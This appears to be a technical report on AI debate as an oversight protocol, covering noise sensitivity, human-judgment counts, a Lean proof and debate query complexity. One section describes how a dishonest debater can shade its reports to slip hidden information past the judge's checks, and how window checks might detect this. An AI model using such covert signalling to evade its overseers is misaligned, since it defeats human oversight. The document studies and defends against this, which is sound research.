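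Two things change from the noise-free version. Even when a good contract exists, A might submit a mediocre draft that M accepts half the time. The theorem gives no guarantee for that draft, and A would win roughly half of the debates over it. The Lipschitz condition also becomes harder to satisfy. It must hold for every input to M, and that input now includes w, so K must be large enough for every draft A could submit, including drafts that A has worded to divide opinion.

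### K for three computations

How useful Theorem 6.2 is depends on the size of K, which is easy to calculate for simple voting rules. Suppose M makes m queries, each answered yes with the same probability p, and an extra yes can never turn acceptance into rejection. The Margulis–Russo formula, which *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) proves, then gives the rate at which the acceptance probability changes with p. This rate is the sum, over all m answers, of the chance that flipping that answer would flip the verdict. K is the largest average slope of the acceptance probability between the true p and any other value. The numbers in the rest of this discussion are this report's own calculations.

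**A majority vote with a clear margin.** M asks 10,001 people, each of whom says yes with probability 80%, and accepts if more than half say yes. To change the verdict, another oracle's probability of a yes would have to be about 50%, a difference of 0.3. The verdict's probability can't change by more than 1, so K stays below 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The same bound holds for a million people. In general, K is at most about one divided by the margin.

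Now suppose people are almost evenly split, with 50.22% who would say yes, just enough for M to accept with probability 2/3. One answer changes the majority only if the other 10,000 split evenly, which happens a little less than 1% of the time. Summing this probability over all 10,001 answers gives a slope of nearly 80, and K is about 78. For m answers, K is about 0.8√m. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) uses the same argument to show that the slope of a majority vote is at most of order √m for any p.

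Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use a similar pair of examples for a different protocol. A claim supported by two-thirds of the published papers survives a few mistakes, but a single bad paper overturns a claim supported by 50 papers out of 99. They argue for being very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy judgments at every step and would fail if any one of them changed.

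Suppose M checks a contract by asking about each of its 2,000 clauses once, and accepts only if every answer is yes. If each clause has a 99.98% chance of approval, M accepts with probability 67%. If that chance rose to 100%, M would always accept. A change of 0.0002 in the probability of each yes therefore changes the probability of acceptance by 0.33, so K is about 1,650. In general, K is of order m, which is close to the worst possible.

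A majority vote can't be this sensitive. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) includes an exercise to prove that, at p = 1/2, majority is the most sensitive of all rules in which an extra yes never changes the result from yes to no. The sensitivity of any such rule is therefore at most of order √m there. Another exercise shows that sensitivity can reach order m if p can depend on m. The contract is an example, because it works only when p is within about 1/m of certainty.

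### Repeating each check

The contract program has a more basic problem than its large K. If 90% of lawyers approve each sound clause, M accepts a flawless contract with probability 0.9²⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. The program is usable only if lawyers are almost unanimous on every clause.

M can address both problems by asking for several opinions on each clause, taking the majority, and accepting the contract if the majority approves every clause. Chen and colleagues, whose single-prover proofs also need a computation that tolerates some wrong answers, suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. A post by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) likewise makes M responsible for sampling enough answers to overcome the noise.

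With 21 opinions per clause and 90% approval, a sound clause loses its vote about once in 740,000 times, and M accepts a flawless contract with probability 99.7%. K falls to about 8.6. The contract would be likely to fail only if approval dropped to around 80% on every clause.

The number of opinions needed grows only with the logarithm of m. Suppose that on every clause, the share of people who approve is at least γ away from one half, in either direction, and M asks for k opinions on each. There are two kinds of shift to consider:

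- If some probability moves by γ/2 or more, the ratio of the verdict's shift to the answers' shift is at most 2/γ, because the verdict's probability can't move by more than 1.
- If all probabilities move by less than γ/2, every clause keeps a margin of at least γ/2. An answer matters only if the other k − 1 answers on its clause split evenly, which has a probability of at most e^(−γ²(k−1)/2). Summing over all mk answers gives a slope of at most mk·e^(−γ²(k−1)/2).

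Once k is a large enough multiple of (log m)/γ², the second bound is below 2/γ, and K is at most about 2/γ however many clauses the contract has.

The argument fails if a clause splits people evenly. The majority vote on that clause is then a coin flip, so M accepts an otherwise sound contract half the time. This means M doesn't decide the question, and Theorem 6.2 no longer applies. One such clause doesn't make K very large, since the slope of a 21-person majority vote at a tie is only 3.7. Asking more people won't help if opinion really is evenly divided, and it won't correct a mistake that most lawyers share.

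The extra opinions add no direct work for the judge, because the debaters simulate them, and they also reduce the debaters' work. With one check per clause, K² is of order m² and the honest debater's time is of order m³ log m. With about log m checks per clause, that time falls to order m(log m)².

| Computation | Questions M asks | K | K² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 80% yes | 10,001 | below 3.4 | below 12 |
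| Majority vote, 50.22% yes | 10,001 | 78 | 6,100 |
| All 2,000 clauses must pass, one opinion each, 99.98% approval | 2,000 | 1,650 | 2.7 million |
| All 2,000 clauses must pass, majority of 21 opinions each, 90% approval | 42,000 | 8.6 | 74 |

### When the protocol saves human answers

Without a debate, people could answer all of M's questions, at most T in total. With the protocol, the judge asks on the order of K² questions, so the protocol saves effort only if K² is smaller than T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state the condition as K = o(√T), meaning K grows more slowly than the square root of T. They describe a constant K as the most interesting case.

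The near tie is right at this limit, since (0.8√m)² = 0.64m. The constant in front of K² then makes the debate require far more judgments than the full survey. For the contract with one opinion per clause, K² is 2.7 million before the constant is applied, more than a thousand times the 2,000 questions the debate was meant to save. Summaries that omit K, such as the "O(1) queries" in the informal theorem on Brown-Cohen and colleagues' conference slides, are therefore true only for programs that are robust to noise.

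Comparing K with √T also somewhat favors the protocol, because T includes steps that need no human. It is fairer to compare K² with the number of questions people would have to answer without debate. For the contract with 1,024 passages, that number is 523,776, one for each pair, but T rises to about 20 billion if M copies out the text of each question. If a version of M had K = 1,000, K would be well under √T, which is about 141,000, but K² would be a million, nearly twice the number of questions.

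### The proof in Lean

Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's three authors, wrote a version of the proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, 2023) calls the theorem fairly simple and the work a fun exercise that helped him learn the new version of Lean. He also wanted the basic definitions in place for later results.

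In the program, Alice, Bob and Vera stand for A, B and the judge. At each step Alice gives a probability. If Bob accepts it, the program draws the next bit with that probability, and if he rejects it, Vera decides the debate. A computation in this framework can use the oracle only by querying it, so Lean can count each player's queries separately.

The formal statement differs from the paper's in several ways:

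- The random draw is built into the rules. In the paper, the debaters produce it from their two secret numbers, and Lean doesn't check that part.
- Lean counts only oracle queries as time. According to the project's description, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the focus is on correctness, and the proof leaves out memory use.
- The Lipschitz condition applies to one input at a time, where the paper requires a single K for all inputs. This makes the theorem slightly stronger, because a contract with clear-cut clauses can have a small K even if M is very sensitive on other contracts. The judge still needs an upper bound on K before the debate starts, since d depends on it.
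- The numerical constants are different, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version.

The formal theorem gives both completeness and soundness as 3/5. Irving explained that these are probabilities of success and only need to be above 1/2. Soundness of 3/5 means that an honest B wins at least 3/5 of the time, which is equivalent to the paper's guarantee that a false claim succeeds at most 2/5 of the time.

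The Lean version also avoids the problem with repeated questions. At every step, Alice, Bob and Vera receive the whole transcript so far, which is one bit longer each time, so no question can repeat within a debate.

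## How many judgments the noisy protocol asks for, and what they can detect

When debater B aborts over a question to the oracle, the judge in the stochastic protocol puts that question to r = 192 d² ln 100 people. Here d is 150K rounded up, and K bounds how far the verdict's probability can move for each unit of error in the answers' probabilities. For K = 1, d is 150 and r is about 19.9 million. For K = 10, r is about 2 billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues print the formula without evaluating it, and their theorem gives the number only as O(K²). (Figures below that name no source are own working.)

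In the caffeine example, K is about 1 if the conclusion depends on a single study. At five minutes per answer, the judge would need 1.7 million hours, or about 830 working years, to settle whether A was right that 3/4 of people would see a flaw in that study. Other programs need far more:

| Program | Questions people would answer without a debate | K | Answers needed to settle one dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
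| Majority vote, 80% yes | 10,001 | 3.2 | 200 million |
| Majority vote, 50.22% yes | 10,001 | 78 | 121 billion |
| All 2,000 clauses must pass, one opinion each | 2,000 | 1,650 | 54 trillion |
| All 2,000 clauses must pass, majority of 21 opinions each | 42,000 | 8.6 | 1.5 billion |

In all four cases, asking people every question directly would take far fewer judgments than the debate. A more robust program helps only up to a point, because K can't fall much below 1. Suppose M accepts a true claim with probability above 2/3, but would certainly reject it if people answered differently. The change in answers shifts the verdict's probability by more than 2/3, and no answer's probability can shift by more than 1, so K is above 2/3. Even if K were 2/3, r would be 8.8 million.

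### How far the constants fall

The constants look chosen to make the proof easy, and the protocol could probably use fewer judgments with a tighter sampling bound, a different choice of d, or a different split of the permitted error between the debaters and the judge. These figures are therefore not an estimate of the minimum number of judgments a debate needs.

The proof requires the share of yes answers in the judge's sample to fall within 1/(8d) of the true probability at least 98% of the time. It bounds the chance that N answers miss by s or more at 2e^(−s²N/3). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Holland and colleagues use in part of their analysis, gives 2e^(−2s²N), so a sixth of the answers are enough. That is 32 d² ln 100 answers, or 3.3 million for K = 1, with nothing else in the protocol changed. With the original r, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the judge's chance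 of a bad sample is at most two in a trillion, though the proof allows two in a hundred.

The choice of d matters more. With d = 150K, undetected lies can change the verdict's probability by at most 1/150, which is small compared with the 1/3 of cases that M itself may get wrong. With d = 10K, they can change it by up to 1/10. The honest side's guarantee drops from 63% to 54%, the cap on a liar's success rises from 40% to 49%, and r falls to 14,700. Below about d = 9.4K, the cap exceeds 50% and the guarantee is no longer useful.

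The judge rules for A if the sample comes within 1/(4d) of A's report, and the proof allows half of that tolerance for errors in A's estimate. But the debaters' simulated answers use no human time, so both debaters could simulate enough to make their errors negligible. B could then wait to object until a report is off by 1/d, and the judge could use a tolerance of 1/(2d), all of it for the judge's sampling error. This takes 2 d² ln 100 human answers, about 920 for K = 1 and d = 10K. The debaters would have to predict the share of yes answers to within roughly half a percentage point, compared with a twelfth of a point in the published protocol.

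| Version of the protocol | Answers per dispute | Honest A wins at least | Dishonest A wins at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, d = 150K | 19.9 million × K² | 63% | 40% |
| With Hoeffding's inequality | 3.3 million × K² | 63% | 40% |
| Also with d = 10K | 14,700 × K² | 54% | 49% |
| Also with near-exact debaters | 920 × K² | 65% | 45% |

Simulated answers can also reduce K. If M takes a majority of 201 opinions instead of 21 on each of the 2,000 clauses, K falls from 8.6 to about 3.3, because approval would have to drop from 90% to about 60% on every clause before the contract failed. M is then almost always right, so even with d = 4K, an honest A wins at least 97% of debates and a dishonest A at most 27%. The judge asks about 1,600 people, which takes 134 hours of lawyers' time. Without a debate, getting 21 opinions on every clause would take 42,000 answers and 3,500 hours.

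The protocol can save human effort on a contract of this size, but only after a lot of tuning and with debaters that predict lawyers very well. It is more useful for longer contracts, because the number of human answers it needs stays roughly constant if M takes enough opinions on each clause, while asking people everything requires more answers as the contract grows.

The size of a real pool of raters also limits how many judgments are needed. If "human judgment" means the view of a random member of a pool of 5,000 lawyers, and each lawyer would give a stable answer, then asking all 5,000 gives the exact probability. No dispute could then need more than 5,000 answers, even if the formula gives a larger number.

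### Why the square of K remains

The growth with K² comes from the statistics of sampling, so better constants don't change it. Suppose A's reported probability is too high by δ on a question that splits people about evenly. Among N answers, the judge should find about δN fewer yes answers than A's report implies. But chance alone moves the number of yes answers by about √N/2. The judge can detect the shortfall only if δN is a few times larger than √N/2, so N has to grow in proportion to 1/δ².

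A liar who shifts every report by δ can move the verdict's probability by up to Kδ. To raise a false claim's chance of being accepted from 1/3 to 1/2, the liar needs a δ of 1/(6K). To detect a shift of that size with a 2% chance of error either way, a judge needs about 150K² answers. That is roughly the minimum for a judge who settles the debate by sampling one question. The published count is about 130,000 times higher.

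The test needs fewer answers when people nearly agree, because chance then moves the count less. The program that asks for one opinion on each of 2,000 clauses has a K of 1,650, but 99.98% of people approve each clause. A test that took this into account could detect a shift of 1/(10K) with about 900,000 answers instead of 1.2 billion. In general, if every answer's probability is within about 1/K of certainty, the number of answers grows with K rather than K². But because the fragile contract's K is nearly as large as its number of clauses, a dispute over it would still take about 900,000 answers, while people could check the contract itself with 2,000.

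### Worst case and expected cost

The figures so far are worst cases, since the judge asks for human judgments only if B aborts over a question to the oracle. If B does so in one debate out of ten, the judge asks for an average of r/10 judgments per debate.

When both debaters follow their instructions, aborts are very rare. The proof bounds B's chance of aborting by mistake at 1/(50T) per step, or 2% for the whole debate, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound that is practically zero. A debate between two competent, honest systems therefore almost always uses no human answers.

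Competitive training may not lead to such restraint. In the game that Brown-Cohen and colleagues define, the payoffs depend only on who wins, so B has no incentive to save human time. Suppose M takes a majority vote among 10,001 people, and the transcript already contains 5,001 yes answers. B will lose if it waits. If it aborts over one of the remaining questions, it has a small chance of winning because the judge's sample might miss A's report. A B trained only to win should always take that chance, and every such abort uses the full r answers. Deducting a few percent of the stakes from B's payoff for a failed abort would remove the incentive. The penalty would have almost no effect on an honest B's expected payoff, because an honest B with a good reason to abort wins more than 98% of the time.

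The judge could also stop sampling early. If A reports that 3/4 of people see a flaw in a study and the true share is 1/4, about a hundred answers are enough to reject the report. The judge needs the full sample only when A's report is honest or differs very slightly from the true share.

### Getting from 60% to 99%

The theorem guarantees the honest side a win in only 3/5 of debates. If the judge holds N independent debates and takes the majority outcome, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance of a wrong result at e^(−2(0.1)²N). By this bound, 99% reliability takes about 230 debates, though a direct calculation with the binomial distribution gives about 130. With the published constants and K = 1, 230 debates could use 4.6 billion human answers.

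Repeating the computation inside M, where the debaters do the work, takes fewer human answers than repeating whole debates. A new program can run M 101 times and take the majority answer. If M is right 2/3 of the time, the new program is right 99.98% of the time. Its K is up to 3.9 times larger, so one dispute needs up to 15 times as many human answers. An honest A then wins a single debate with probability at least 95%, and a dishonest A with probability at most 7%. Reaching 95% by repeating whole debates would multiply the worst-case number of human answers by 150.

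### Why training may not need it

A person who relies on the verdict of one debate needs that verdict to be right. Training averages over many debates, so it only requires honest play to earn more reward than dishonest play. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' game-theoretic argument for self-play relies on the same point, so it still holds when the honest side wins only 3/5 of debates.

Recent work on training with unreliable graders supports this. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes a simplified model of GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In this model, J is the rate at which the grader accepts good answers (the true-positive rate) minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones (the false-positive rate). Bad answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. The debate guarantees of 3/5 and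 2/5 give J = 0.2. When half of the answers are bad, learning in this model is five times slower at J = 0.2 than with a perfect grader. Training for five times as long takes far fewer debates than holding every debate 230 times.

In the same model, the looser choice of d is a good tradeoff for training. Reducing d from 150K to 10K narrows the gap between the two guarantees from 0.23 to 0.05, which makes learning about 4.6 times slower, but each dispute uses 225 times fewer human answers.

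An experiment in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) supports the same conclusion, although less strongly than its headline numbers suggest. The rewards came from unit tests, with errors added deliberately. With both error rates at 0.05, the average reward peaked at 0.892. With both at 0.40, which matches the debate guarantees, it peaked at 0.851. With both at 0.50, where the grade is unrelated to whether an answer is correct, it still reached 0.781, so most of the score didn't depend on the grader. The grader with 5% errors added 0.111 to that baseline, and the grader with 40% errors added 0.070, a bit under two-thirds as much. All of these runs used the same random seed, so the exact proportion doesn't mean much.

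Real graders' errors cluster, unlike the random errors added here. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies training with test suites that inherently accept some wrong programs. J was positive on average, and wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common in any of the three experimental families, as the theory predicts. In two families, they didn't become rarer either. In one run, close to half of the wrongly granted reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on tasks that a static check could identify in advance.

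Debate could have the same problem. Training averages out the randomness in M and in the judge's sample, which affects all claims alike, but a mistake that most lawyers share affects the same kind of clause every time. J could then be negative for that kind of clause while staying positive overall, and no number of repetitions would correct the mistake.

### Information that the test lets through

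Holland and colleagues analyze a strategy in which A conveys hidden information through errors too small for the judge's test to catch. In their example, the debate is about whether a bridge is unsafe, and A also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. They represent this side issue as a hidden hypothesis Q, equal to +1 or −1. At every step, A reports its estimate of the true probability plus Δ if Q is +1, or minus Δ if Q is −1.

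Theorem 1 shows that this barely reduces A's chance of winning when Δ is below 1/(16d) and B is honest. If M would accept the claim with probability 2/3, A wins between 65.4% and 68% of the time. With the published constants and K = 1, A can shift each report by up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points.

For larger shading, Theorem 2 bounds A's chance of winning by roughly the chance that B doesn't abort in the first round. For a debate of 4,000 steps and an evenly split first question, this bound drops from nearly 100% to about 2% as Δ rises from 0.47/d to 0.53/d. The drop is sharp because B aborts at a difference of 1/(2d) and its own estimate is very accurate. Below that threshold an honest B hardly ever aborts, so A's room for shading seems to be about seven times larger than Theorem 1 guarantees.

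Theorem 3 gives a lower bound on how much information about Q reaches the judge. Holland and colleagues measure this information in bits, as the reduction in uncertainty about Q for someone who sees what the judge sees. The bound is proportional to h·min(1, Δ²T), where h is the initial uncertainty about Q and T is the number of rounds. The theorem assumes that no step is nearly certain and that Q is uncertain to begin with. As the debate gets longer, the information approaches everything there is to know about Q.

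The paper's discussion of the theorem gives the growth as ΔT, but the proof supports Δ²T because each round contributes an amount proportional to Δ². The difference is large when Δ is small. With Δ = 1/2,400, ΔT reaches 1 after 2,400 rounds, but Δ²T reaches 1 only after 5.8 million. In a debate of 4,000 rounds, Δ²T is 0.0007, so the shaded draws convey almost nothing. If A can shade seven times as much, Δ²T reaches 1 after about 120,000 rounds. A program that takes 201 opinions on each of 2,000 clauses has more rounds than that, although A can also shade each report less because K is larger.

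These figures assume that the judge sees only the drawn bits unless B aborts. The reports can reveal much more, and Holland and colleagues show that a single disputed report can disclose Q completely. An honest estimate from R simulated answers is always a multiple of 1/R, so most choices of Δ move the report to a value that isn't, in a direction that depends on Q. The same method would work on anyone who reads A's reports in the logs of an ordinary debate. Rounding the reports would make this harder, and Holland and colleagues mention reporting precision as one thing designers could change.

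The measure covers information available to the judge, whether or not anyone notices it, so it is not an estimate of how much a person would take in. To recover Q from the drawn bits, a reader would have to know the true probabilities and keep a tally over thousands of rounds. A second AI system could do this much more easily than a human judge.

### Checking for drift

Holland and colleagues propose a second kind of challenge, the window check, in which B claims that A's reports have drifted in one direction over the last W rounds. The judge samples human answers for each of those rounds, adds up the differences between the samples and A's reports, and rules against A if the total is at least √W/(4d). A constant shift adds up over the window while random errors partly cancel, so a longer window can reveal a smaller shift.

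By Theorem 4, if A shades every report by at least 1/(d√W), it wins at most 1/150 of the time against an honest B. An A that doesn't shade wins at least 3/5 of debates over true claims.

The check needs W × 192 d² ln(100W) human answers. With K = 1 and a window of 100 rounds, this is about 4 billion, or 200 times as many as an ordinary dispute needs. The check would catch shading of 1/(10d), which is still above the 1/(16d) that Theorem 1 allows. Catching shading of 1/(16d) requires a window of 256 rounds and about 11 billion answers.

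Better constants would lower these numbers, but detecting a shift of Δ would still take on the order of 1/Δ² answers, whether the judge asks about a single round or spreads the questions over a window of many rounds. The advantage of the window is that it doesn't add to the debaters' work per round, whereas a stricter test of single rounds would require both debaters to estimate every probability more accurately.

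The number of answers required is especially hard to justify if the aim is to keep Q nearly secret. To limit the leak to a tenth of a bit, Δ²T has to stay below about 0.035. The window test can enforce this only if d²W is at least 29T, and the judge would then need more than 250 answers per round, even with the constants above that require the fewest answers. People could answer all of M's questions with less effort. As with ordinary disputes, the judge needs these answers only if B makes the challenge, so the threat of a check might deter A without anyone having to answer.

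A could also avoid the check by adding ΔQ in odd rounds and subtracting it in even rounds. The differences would cancel over the window, but a reader who knows the pattern would learn just as much. Holland and colleagues say their guarantee limits the particular strategy they studied and doesn't make the transcript confidential.

An answer can disclose information without any shading. Holland and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a list for any marked entry. If Q determines which half of the list contains most of the marked entries, an honest random search returns an entry from that half three times out of four. The answer is correct either way, but the half it comes from is evidence about Q.

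In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove a more general limit. They ask whether a judge can verify a conclusion drawn from confidential data without learning the data. For example, an employer may need to know that a worker is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's judgment of medical records that the employer shouldn't see. They show that no protocol can do this for every computation that consults an oracle, even if the judge can run for as long as the computation itself. The secret in their proof is like the structure of a molecule that passes every test in a long series. A dishonest system could claim that a random molecule had passed them all. The judge can expose this only by testing that molecule, so a reliable judge must also test the real one, which requires knowing its structure.

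The result extends to debate. If both debaters have the confidential data, a dishonest one can send it to the judge. If only the honest debater has it, no protocol can guarantee in general that the opponent and the judge won't recover it.

Chiesa and colleagues get around the limit by having the oracle digitally sign each answer, so that a single AI system can prove it received those answers without showing them. This protects the data and saves the judge's time, but it doesn't reduce the number of human judgments. A debater can predict a physician's answer but can't forge the signature, so the physician has to answer every question that M asks.

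## Debate query complexity: how few bits a judge must read

The protocols so far limit how many questions reach a person. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how much of the input and the debate the judge has to look at, counted in bits. (Numerical examples below are own working unless they name a source.)

In the model used to define debate query complexity, both debaters know an n-bit input x and a yes-or-no function f. One argues that f(x) = 1, the other that f(x) = 0, and they take turns writing bits for a fixed number of rounds. The judge is a deterministic rule with no access to a human oracle. It reads single bits of the input or the debate, can choose each bit based on those it has already read, and must give a verdict after at most ℓ bits. Debate query complexity, or DQC(f), is the smallest ℓ at which the correct debater can win against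 any opponent. The definition doesn't limit the length of the debate or the debaters' computing power.

### Upper bounds from circuits

A circuit computes f with gates that each combine two values into one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Size and depth each give an upper bound on DQC.

To see how depth affects the number of bits the judge reads, suppose a contract covers four obligations. Each has a main clause and a backup clause, and the contract passes if every obligation has at least one clause that works. The input is eight bits, one per clause. A claims that the contract passes. B disputes this and uses two bits to name an obligation for which it says neither clause works. A then uses one bit to name the clause it says does work. The judge reads these three bits and the input bit for that clause,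 four bits in all.

In general, the debaters walk from the output gate down to one input of the circuit. At an AND gate, the debater who claims the value is 0 picks one of the gate's inputs and claims it is 0. At an OR gate, the debater who claims the value is 1 picks an input and claims it is 1. The debater who is right always has a correct choice, so the circuit input they reach decides the debate. For circuits of AND and OR gates, this proves that DQC(f) is at most the depth plus one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues adapted the walk from a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised to study circuit depth.

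The depth bound is poor for circuits that are small but deep. With 1,000 inputs, a million gates and a depth of 1,000, it allows the judge to read 1,001 bits, which is more than the whole input. Cross-examination does much better here. A writes down the value of every gate, B names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. This gives

DQC(f) ≤ log₂(size) + 3,

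or 23 bits for the million gates.

A smaller circuit shows where the bits go. Suppose 17 people vote yes or no, and A claims that the number of yes votes is even. A chain of 16 XOR gates can keep a running parity, which is 1 when the count so far is odd. Gate 1 combines votes 1 and 2, gate 2 combines the result with vote 3, and gate 16 adds vote 17. If the count is really odd, A still has to write 0 for gate 16. Say A writes true values up to gate 8 and a false one at gate 9. B objects to gate 9, and the judge reads

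- four bits in which B gives the number of the gate,
- A's value for gate 9, which is 0,
- A's value for gate 8, which is 1,
- vote 10, which is a no.

Adding a no vote can't change an odd count to an even one, so B wins after the judge has read seven bits. If A had written only true values, gate 16 would show 1, and B would win by pointing to that gate. If the count is even and A is honest, every gate passes the check and B loses wherever it points.

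The depth bound gives 11 bits for the same function, because a balanced tree over 17 votes has five levels of XORs and each XOR takes two levels of AND and OR gates.

### Everything debate can decide

The same method can check the judge's own work. In the 2018 game, the judge reads the whole debate and runs a polynomial-time test on it. Suppose that test is a circuit of m gates. After the debate ends, A writes down the value of every gate, and B names one that is wrong. The judge then reads log₂ m + 3 bits instead of running the test. Applying the method again doesn't help, because the new judge's rule could need about 8m gates as a circuit, which would raise the count to log₂ m + 6 bits.

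This lemma leads to the main theorem, that PSPACE/poly is exactly the set of problems with DQC of order log n. PSPACE/poly contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and a polynomially long hint that depends only on the input's length.

One direction follows from the 2018 result that debate can decide everything in PSPACE. The judge's test in such a debate has at most n^c gates for some constant c, so reading about c·log₂ n bits is enough.

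For the other direction, suppose the judge reads at most a·log₂ n bits. After each bit, the judge has two possible next steps, so across all possible runs it can read fewer than n^a different bits. The debaters can skip every round that the judge can never read. An honest debater imagines some reply from the opponent in the skipped round and continues from there, which is safe because its strategy wins against every reply. The remaining debate has polynomial length, and the judge's rule fits in a table of polynomial size, which can serve as the hint.

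Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume unbounded debaters and leave limited ones as an open problem. The assumption matters little for a function with a small circuit, since each debater only has to evaluate the circuit once. It matters for the harder problems in PSPACE/poly, because the cross-examination is still built on the 2018 debate. Reducing how much the judge reads doesn't help an honest debater who lacks the compute to count the primes.

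### The least a judge can read

A judge that reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 different bits over all its runs. If f depends on every one of its n input bits, all n must be reachable, so ℓ must be greater than log₂ n. The judge therefore has to read at least four bits for the contract with eight clauses, so the protocol above is the best possible. For the 17 votes, it has to read at least five, and cross-examination uses seven.

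Randomness hardly changes this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a randomised judge who errs at most a third of the time must still read at least log₂ n − 3 bits. For each input bit i, they take two inputs that differ only in that bit and have different right answers. They construct one debate that could occur on either input, in which the debater arguing for 0 plays honestly for the first input and the debater arguing for 1 plays honestly for the second. A judge who doesn't read bit i can't distinguish the two cases, so it gets one of them wrong. If the judge reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits, then for any outcome of its coin flips it can reach fewer than an eighth of the input bits. It gets one of the two cases wrong for each of the remaining bits, so its error rate is at least 7/16, which is more than the permitted third.

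They also show how to remove the judge's randomness. If a randomised judge reads q bits of a k-round debate about an n-bit input, a deterministic judge needs to read at most q + log₂(2k + n) + 10 bits. With a million input bits and a million rounds, that is at most 32 extra bits.

### Is it really 20 bits for a million?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that for an input of a million bits, the judge needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem. But log₂ of a million is 19.9, so 20 is the minimum for any function that depends on the whole input. What their protocol actually uses depends on the size of the circuit under examination:

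| Circuit size, for n = 1,000,000 | Bits in B's pointer | Bits at the disputed gate | Total | What A writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n gates | 20 | 3 | 23 | 125 kilobytes |
| n² gates | 40 | 3 | 43 | 125 gigabytes |
| n³ gates | 60 | 3 | 63 | 125 petabytes |

So "around 20" is the leading term for a circuit of roughly linear size, and the O in O(log n) leaves out the exponent. This correction makes little difference to the judge, since 43 bits is less than six characters of text. As in the noise-free protocol, the debaters' work (last column) is the tighter limit.

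### How much of this a person reads

Nearly all of these bits encode an address, which a program can follow. Only three describe the disputed gate, however large the circuit is.

The difference is clearest when the input bits are themselves human answers. In the 1,024-passage contract, let each of the 523,776 input bits record whether a lawyer would find one pair of passages compatible. The contract passes if all the bits are 1. B names a pair with 19 bits, and the judge looks up one answer, so DQC is at most 20. The judge must read at least 19 bits, but only one of the 20 requires a lawyer's judgment, because the other 19 just identify the pair. If the contract had a thousand times as many pairs, the judge would read ten more bits and the lawyer would still answer one question.

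Human answers can also be part of the circuit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how this would affect the query budget. If some gates sent a question of l bits to a person and answers were consistent, the judge would settle a dispute over such a gate by reading log₂ m + l + 1 bits and getting one human answer, as in the noise-free protocol. With noisy answers, only the number of people asked would grow.

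The cross-examination lemma doesn't work for every human judge, because A can write out the judge's test gate by gate only if everybody knows the circuit. If a person judges a 10,000-word debate by overall impression, nobody has a circuit for that impression. The whole decision is then one gate whose question is 10,000 words long, and the person has to read all of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues raise the same difficulty for judges that are large language models, whose structure the debaters can't use. The logarithmic bound therefore reduces human reading only if somebody has first broken the judgment down into small questions joined by explicit rules.

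### Reading a constant number of bits

In the 1990s, Anne Condon, Joan Feigenbaum, Carsten Lund and Peter Shor proved that every problem in PSPACE has a probabilistically checkable debate system, in which a randomised judge can decide the debate by reading a constant number of its bits. This appears to contradict the lower bound of log₂ n − 3 for randomised judges.

Condon and colleagues count only the bits their judge reads from the debate, and they let it read the entire input. If reads of the input counted too, the argument with pairs of inputs would also apply to their judge. For a million-bit input, a judge with a "constant" query count may read a few bits of the debate and up to a million bits of the input.

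Another difference is that their judge flips on the order of log n coins to choose where to look. The debaters write in a redundant code that spreads any lie over much of the record, so a few random checks are likely to find it. In a DQC protocol, B tells the judge where to look, and the judge must read log n bits to get that address. With coin flips, the judge doesn't need the address, but the verdict is wrong with some small probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow randomness only in how the judge evaluates a rule that would always give the right verdict if followed in full.

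Later work on these systems has mostly tried to reduce the judge's memory and coin flips. Demirci and Say (2012), in *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness*, show that when debaters see everything, a judge with a fixed amount of memory can check any problem in P using a constant number of coin flips, but only very simple pattern-matching problems (the regular languages) without coins. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, makes the chance of error arbitrarily small, even when a judge's failure to reach a verdict counts as an error.

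In Gezer's protocol, one debater repeatedly reports what several reading heads see on the input, and the judge secretly picks one head to follow. The choice must be secret because a debater who knew it could lie about the other heads. With ten heads and a 1% limit on errors, the formula gives 90 rounds and 360 coin flips, regardless of the input's length. But the judge still reads the whole debate in order, so the protocol reduces how much memory the judge needs, not how much it reads.

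None of these savings carry over to a judge that depends on human opinion, because the redundant code, like the PCP theorem, requires an explicit description of the check. The contract example shows that better techniques alone would not remove this limit. Suppose one of the 523,776 pairs conflicts, and only a lawyer can recognise the conflict. If the judge reads ten bits of the debate, then for any outcome of its coin flips those bits can lead it to at most 1,024 different pairs. A judge that asks one question therefore finds a randomly placed conflict at most 0.2% of the time. If it asks about any other pair, it can't distinguish this contract from a sound one. B must be able to tell the judge which pair to ask about, which takes about log n bits.

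### The link to circuit lower bounds

The size bound also implies that proving strong lower bounds on DQC is very hard. If DQC(f) is at least log₂ n + 6, then log₂(size) + 3 must be at least as large, so every circuit for f has at least 8n gates. Complexity theorists have tried for decades to show that some explicit function, meaning one in P or at least in NP, needs large circuits. For 2²⁰ input bits, every function that depends on all of them has a DQC of at least 21. Proving that one explicit function has a DQC of at least log₂ n + 6, which here is 26, would take only five more bits and would be a major result.

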